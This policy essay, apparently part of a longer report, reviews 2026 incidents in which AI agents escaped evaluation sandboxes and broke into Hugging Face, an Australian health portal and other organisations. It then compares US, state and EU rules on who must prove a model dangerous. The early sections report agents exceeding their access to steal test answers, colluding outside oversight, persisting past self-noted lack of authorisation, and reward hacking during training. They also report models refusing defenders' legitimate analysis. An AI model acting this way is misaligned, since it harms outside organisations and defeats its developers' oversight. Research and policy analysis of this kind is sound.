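The damage was real but limited. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. According to *Scoop*, the only customer material the agents reached was a set of test answers in five datasets. The agents also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets but gained nothing by it. Most already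 had the answer that OpenAI's scoring program checked for, but they wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had found it.

### The other disclosures

The table follows the Associated Press chronology *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), with details added from other reports. A dash means these reports give no date or mention no response.

| Incident | Began | Discovery | Disclosure | Days from start to disclosure | Official response |
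|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 9 | Hugging Face, week of July 13; OpenAI, July 19 | July 16; OpenAI's role, July 21 | 7; 12 | Alabama subpoena about 35 days after OpenAI's admission |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | — | Government told September 10; public told September 24 | 84; 98 | Portal closed; inquiry into possible criminal charges |
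| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | — | September 18 | 110–140 | — |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | — | Review of past tests | July 30 | — | — |
| Meta's model enters one company | — | — | August 5 | — | — |
| OpenAI agents act unexpectedly on US government websites | Summer | Review of past activity | September 25 | — | Agencies report no loss of private data or harm to their systems |

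The Australian portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the breach in an email to a government department's generic address. Officials weren't confident that they understood it until a technical briefing 12 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI replied that it notified officials after discovering the activity and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026). A law requiring prompt reports would fix the delay if OpenAI discovered the activity in July and was slow to report it, but not if slow monitoring kept OpenAI from discovering it until September.

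The American cases were milder. Agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Within hours of its own disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

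The intrusion at Hugging Face was the first of these cases to become public, but at least four organisations had already had similar intrusions. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

Companies can also miss such cases without hiding anything. Anthropic found its three after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each break-in happened in a single run, a reviewer who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 98% chance of missing all three.

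### Had evaluations predicted this?

Earlier tests had predicted the models' abilities quite well. The UK's AI Security Institute had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations. OpenAI concluded from the intrusion that these "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

There was less evidence on whether models would use those abilities without permission. METR had warned in 2025 that a model might act against its developer's wishes before it was released, and Anthropic's experiments had linked cheating to sabotage. Neither estimated how likely a model was to attack an outside company or identified the conditions under which it would.

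OpenAI had more specific evidence in its own training records. When its staff reviewed them, they found that attempts to probe the test environment and to communicate with other agents without permission had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. In some cases the training had rewarded such methods. But by the time of this review, OpenAI had tuned its monitoring software to look for these behaviors, so the pattern would have been harder to see in June.

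The tasks the agents discussed were another clue. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack, 93% were among those 198. A model that never gives up on a task it can't do will keep looking for other ways to finish, and OpenAI had not given its agents a good way to stop.

Evaluations are supposed to reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. In 2026, eight of the nine break-ins happened during evaluations of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed separate incidents in tests that outside parties ran on its models, including one in which the AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. A legislature that requires more testing of dangerous abilities will also need rules on how securely companies and evaluators run the tests.

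### What governments did next

Officials don't always wait for an incident before acting. The US government took its most forceful step of the year, the Commerce Department's June 12 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before any of these incidents became public. The order followed a researcher's report about a way around safeguards.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, authorities mostly investigated. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies became public on September 30. Australia went further, with an inquiry that will consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The inquiry will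 also examine why Australian security agencies didn't notice the health department breach themselves.

Officials had previously investigated what chatbots told users, but these investigations examined what a developer's models had done during internal tests. A subpoena doesn't restrict a model, however. In late September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The AP reports up to September 30 mention no federal order restricting a model because of the incidents.

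Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a medicine had killed more than 100 people. The AI incidents of 2026 were a warning, but they killed nobody, so legislators may feel much less pressure to create new powers.

The companies reacted faster than governments did. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company is stopping. It is also unclear how much of the change the incident caused. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and cited the hacking abilities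 of its Astra model as another reason. OpenAI based its September decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on safety tests.

### Did the evidence arrive in time?

There is a good case that waiting for evidence worked. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Within about ten weeks of the attack, two leading developers had paused training and investigators in two countries were at work. The incidents also persuaded some sceptics, such as Ben Lorica, to support mandatory incident reports.

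By waiting, legislators also learned that a law covering only models on sale would have missed the model that did most of the damage.

Hugging Face's experience shows that some precautions can hinder defenders. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights.

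OpenAI's staff saw the first evidence of danger about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when agents reached the internet without permission, but the tests continued. No regulator is known to have had this information. A regulator who waits for evidence relies on it reaching someone who will act on it, and in May and June that did not happen even inside OpenAI.

If the law had required developers to report any escape from a closed test within 15 days of noticing it, a regulator would have heard about the May escapes by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. The duty would have had to cover every escape, even those staff didn't think were serious, because OpenAI's staff didn't recognise how serious the May escapes were.

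The timing of the attack is the best evidence against waiting for proof of harm. The attack took the agents four days, and OpenAI traced it to its own models a week after it ended. If the agents had done something irreversible, the proof would have come too late for any regulator to prevent it.

The damage was limited partly because the agents were only trying to get test answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who observed that the agent ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. That is somewhat reassuring about this model, but not about a model with a different goal or a criminal using the same abilities.

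Outsiders can't fully check how OpenAI handled the early warnings. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour. They focused on July 7 to 13, and their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation.

### Were these ordinary security lapses?

Many critics of the industry blame the companies' security rather than any tendency of the models to misbehave. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* partly supports this view: "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." The article also warns that such disclosures can serve as marketing. That motive doesn't explain much about the Hugging Face case, because the victim announced the attack first.

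The security explanation best fits the break-ins during tests run by Irregular, a security startup. Irregular said Meta's case involved the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Anthropic had told its models to break into a machine in a fictional exercise. If the test was connected to the internet by mistake, a model following those instructions could attack a real company, and closing the connection would have prevented the harm.

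The agents found a way around the closed connection at Hugging Face. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking the company was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. A better barrier might have stopped them, but it would not explain why they tried.

The Australian case is the hardest to blame on a faulty hacking test. Albanese assumed the agent was researching spending on medicines for commercial reasons. When the portal denied it information, it gained access anyway. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in. Although this was one of the least harmful incidents, it may be the best evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work.

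The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* makes the opposite complaint, that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. It also objects that the company's technical report included almost no direct quotes from the models' reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post did quote some, but the company chose the extracts.

A regulator could act without settling this dispute. In *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026), the security executive Richard Ford calls good cyber hygiene and access controls essential even for advanced agents. If the incidents were ordinary lapses, a standard process rule about securing tests would have prevented many of them.

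### What one year can settle

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations without a person directing them to, so nobody can reasonably call that risk hypothetical any more. It is less clear whether the incidents meet Casado's demand for a new class of risk. His example was the internet worm, which also spread without further help from its author, and security experts already knew the agents' methods.

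The 2026 incidents don't show how bad the next one will be. None of the nine break-ins was a catastrophe, but if each had the same independent chance of becoming one, that chance could still be anywhere from close to zero to 28%, by the same calculation as for Challenger's nine successful missions. Several of the break-ins happened in tests run by the same contractor, so the nine cases weren't fully independent and provide less information than nine separate failures would.

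It is also not yet known whether the pauses and new safeguards worked. The events OpenAI disclosed in September happened over the summer, at least one of them before the Hugging Face attack, so they don't show that its later fixes failed. To judge the fixes, investigators would need to compare how often agents misbehaved before and after them, with the same monitoring in both periods.

The incidents are also a poor guide to biological risks. Developers run huge numbers of hacking tests, which give a model many chances to do minor damage before it does serious damage, and most victims can change their passwords afterwards. Nobody runs live trials of biological attacks, so there is much less reason to expect a minor incident first.

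## How do current laws and bills divide the burden of proof?

In 2026, legislators and at least one AI company drafted bills that would allow the government to stop a frontier model because it is dangerous, which no US agency has the power to do. The drafts differ on who has to prove the danger and whether the model stays in use while that is being decided. A court case can easily outlast a leading model's time on the market, so a party that benefits from delay may get what it wants even if it loses.

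Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Laws already in force in some US states and the European Union mostly require developers to test their models and report what they find.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only by petitioning a federal court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

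Commerce would have to prove a risk, but nobody would need to have been hurt. A judge can be sure that a risk exists while thinking the disaster itself unlikely, so the hypothetical model that gave novices a 6% chance of a successful biological attack might qualify. The word "imminent" could be a bigger obstacle, because the novices might need a year to prepare.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points to a more unusual term in the draft. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who assess the model. This would end the deference that courts still mostly give agencies on scientific questions. A judge with no training in AI would have to decide what an evaluation result means, and Commerce would lose if the judge remained unsure.

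The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He has a point, although by that stage the judge would already have found a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

Critics also attacked the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assess, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That would weaken Commerce's case in court, because the evaluator might be the department's only source of information from inside the company.

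Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted protection against its abuse. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and said courts should act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

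The Commerce Department's letter in June gives Anthropic some reason to fear abuse, but Mowshowitz concludes from that episode that officials can already take a model down first and argue later. So he would rather give them a formal power to do so, followed by a quick challenge in court. He adds that under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice, so Cimino's comparison to that law supports acting first.

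Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft on preemption (federal law overriding state law) to make it clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also thought it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law. On the burden of proof, he offered only to continue the discussion.

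### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model before justifying the decision. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LawAI reports that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities moved Trahan to support an earlier draft, so at least one legislator was persuaded by a model's capabilities before any disaster occurred. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

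Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The thresholds for deaths and damage are the same as Anthropic's, but the bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk itself must be present or impending while the disaster can be further off. On that reading, the year that novices might need to prepare an attack would not rule out a suspension. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the bill sets no minimum probability, and a developer would surely argue that 6% is too low.

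An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can then ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, and take the case to a federal court in Washington.

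The state keeps the burden of proof, as in Anthropic's draft, but the company bears the cost of delay. If the evidence is inconclusive, the Secretary should lose the hearing, but by then the model may have been unavailable for weeks. A developer in the bill's top tier has revenue of more than $5 billion over three years, or about $205 million every 45 days. Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, since an official could extract concessions by threatening an order, without ever having to defend one.

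The bill contains protections that the June letter lacked. Each order would have to explain what creates the danger, state the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and outside the Secretary's emergency power.

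### Verifiers who can't stop a release

Developers in the top tier would also have to hire a verifier licensed by Commerce, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that it combines one public standard with competing verifiers whose licences the government can revoke.

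A developer would not need its verifier's approval to release a model. After a bad report, it would have 14 days to describe its completed or planned response to the recommended changes, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The penalties in this part of the bill apply to developers that refuse access, miss reports or misrepresent facts, but not to those that fail the assessment. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, which would return the burden of proof to Commerce.

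The verifier would have reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Victims of a disaster would find it much harder to hold a careless verifier to account, because they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, the middle of the three standards of proof in *Addington*.

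### The Senate draft

In September 2026, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

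A company that sues an agency normally has to show that the agency acted unlawfully, so unless the senators chose a different rule, a court would probably uphold a block if the evidence were evenly balanced. That would help the government more than the FRONTIER Act, which makes the Secretary justify the order.

The negotiators later came close to a deal, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to block models. That objection can be consistent with the policy framework it had published a few months earlier, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, because a company can want such a power to exist and also want a court to control it. But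 two bills that both let the government block dangerous models can differ enormously in how often it would do so.

### Rules that produce evidence

Legislators can avoid part of this dispute by writing process rules, which can produce evidence without first requiring proof of harm. Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for such rules.

Most of these proposals concern what developers should tell the government. Developers would register and describe their models, and report on their risk assessments, safety plans, security, computing use, shutdown procedures and monitoring after release. They would also report incidents, and independent assessors would check the risks. Casper and colleagues also want a government institute for AI, protection for whistleblowers, labels on AI-generated content and public access to documents. They want courts to be able to compare a developer's documents with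 those of its competitors, which would put pressure on a company that took fewer precautions than the rest of the industry.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, meets several of these objectives. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and has to prove only that the developer broke one of these rules, not that the model is dangerous.

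New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Rep. Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws. The FRONTIER Act would override much of all three.

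Voluntary commitments require less. In October, the Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", released by the White House and leading AI companies, as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence" on September 29, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms partly as "police yourselves".

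Such a non-binding commitment gives the state no new power, so the state has nothing to prove under it. The state might still bring a deception case against a company that misled customers about keeping its promises. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

### What process rules cost

Casper and colleagues' claim that process rules cost little is plausible for the largest companies. A top-tier developer spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so if complying with the FRONTIER Act cost it $30 million a year, its costs would rise by less than 1%.

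Compliance may be harder for a smaller developer to afford. The bill's middle tier, which has to pay for an annual independent audit, starts at $1 billion in AI spending and $50 million in revenue, both over three years. If compliance cost a company at that threshold $3 million a year, it would add less than 1% to the company's spending but take 18% of its revenue. Both cost figures are guesses.

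The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that disclosure duties, high compliance costs and verifiers with an incentive to audit aggressively will together push developers to restrict lawful speech. A developer that wants a clean report might make its model refuse legitimate questions about biology. This objection is stronger against ongoing assessments of a model than against a duty to report that an agent has escaped from a test.

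Preemption may be the largest drawback. Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding certain rules of their own. A weak process rule does little harm unless it prevents a state from adopting a better one. Hashim complains that Anthropic's version would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen it.

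### Information without the power to act

California's reporting duty also depends partly on harm. Its law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, but OpenAI might still have had to report it under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That part applies only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

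The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of injury. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the Act had been in force, and the internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May had counted as a loss of control, a federal official would have received a report by early June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

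California officials who received such a report could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests. They could have warned other authorities, which would have had to find their own legal power to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have immediately demanded an extra assessment by a verifier. It could have suspended the tests only if they posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to show from a few unexplained internet connections.

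Disclosure therefore deals with one part of the proof-of-harm trap, the shortage of evidence. It doesn't help a regulator who has good evidence but no power to act on it, or who can act only with more proof than the reports provide. Disclosure may still prevent some harm without an order, because companies sometimes change their behavior when others are watching.

### The European Union

The EU puts more of the burden of proof on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that create "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. This compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. A developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but the model keeps its classification unless those arguments persuade the European Commission, even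 if the evidence is inconclusive.

A provider that loses faces moderate consequences. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to release it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report explaining why. These companies have to make a case for safety, but they also decide whether that case is good enough.

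The Commission can examine a model itself. It can ask for further safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026, so there is little experience of how much evidence it will want or the EU's courts will demand from it.

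### Approval before release

US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023. Their milder Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have barred companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, but it did not require the system to pass. Affirmative safety goes further by making release depend on the result.

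Anthropic's chief executive has recently proposed restrictions that would not depend on proof about a particular model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a slower pace at the frontier, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Under traffic law, police can fine a speeding driver without proving that he would have crashed, and evidence that he was driving safely doesn't cancel the fine. But a speed limit requires a quantity that inspectors can measure, and legislators have not yet agreed on one for self-improvement.

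The objection that a duty to prove safety would amount to a ban is correct if the standard is strict enough. In the earlier example, a model that passed the evaluation still had a 6% chance of being dangerous, about 6,000 times Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit.

Some people would accept, for now, a standard that no developer can meet. One is Lifland (2026), who writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable and believes that companies can build AI safely. Anyone who shares Amodei's view needs a standard that a careful developer could meet.

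Drug law offers a possible model. The FDA requires proof that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, not that it is harmless. The FRONTIER Act's definition of adequate safeguards is similar, and Congress could make meeting it a condition of release instead of a question for verifiers. But a drug company can measure common side effects in a trial, whereas an AI developer would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, for a product with no single use.

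A regulator could also approve a release to trusted testers only, like the one OpenAI chose for GPT-6 Astra's most powerful hacking features. A developer would need less evidence to justify a limited release than to justify selling the features to everyone. The developer could collect more evidence during the limited release, although a few trustworthy users would reveal little about what criminals might do.

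An agency could still effectively ban a model by never making a decision. The 1938 drug law guarded against this by letting companies sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object in time. A similar deadline would protect AI developers from delays at an understaffed agency like the EPA, but it would also let them release a model whenever the agency missed the deadline, however weak their evidence was.

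The table orders the designs by how much the state has to prove, starting with the most.

| Design | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce: an imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | Federal court | Foreseeable and imminent risk; no deference to Commerce | The model stays available |
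| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Commerce: a present or impending catastrophic risk | The Secretary makes the finding, then defends it at a hearing and in court | Foreseeable and material risk | The order should fall, but the model is unavailable in the meantime |
| Senate draft | The government judges a model unsafe; the company must probably show that the decision was unlawful | Federal court | Not settled | The block probably stands |
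| State disclosure laws | The state: the developer broke a rule on plans or reports | State court | Ordinary civil standard | Doubt about the danger is irrelevant, and the model stays available |
| White House commitments | Companies: that they follow their own controls | Their auditors and boards | Voluntary | The company decides |
| EU AI Act, classification | The developer: a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk | European Commission | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" | The extra duties apply, but the model can stay on sale |
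| Approval before release | The developer: the risks are below a set level | Regulator | Set by law, for example 1 in 100,000 | The model stays off the market |
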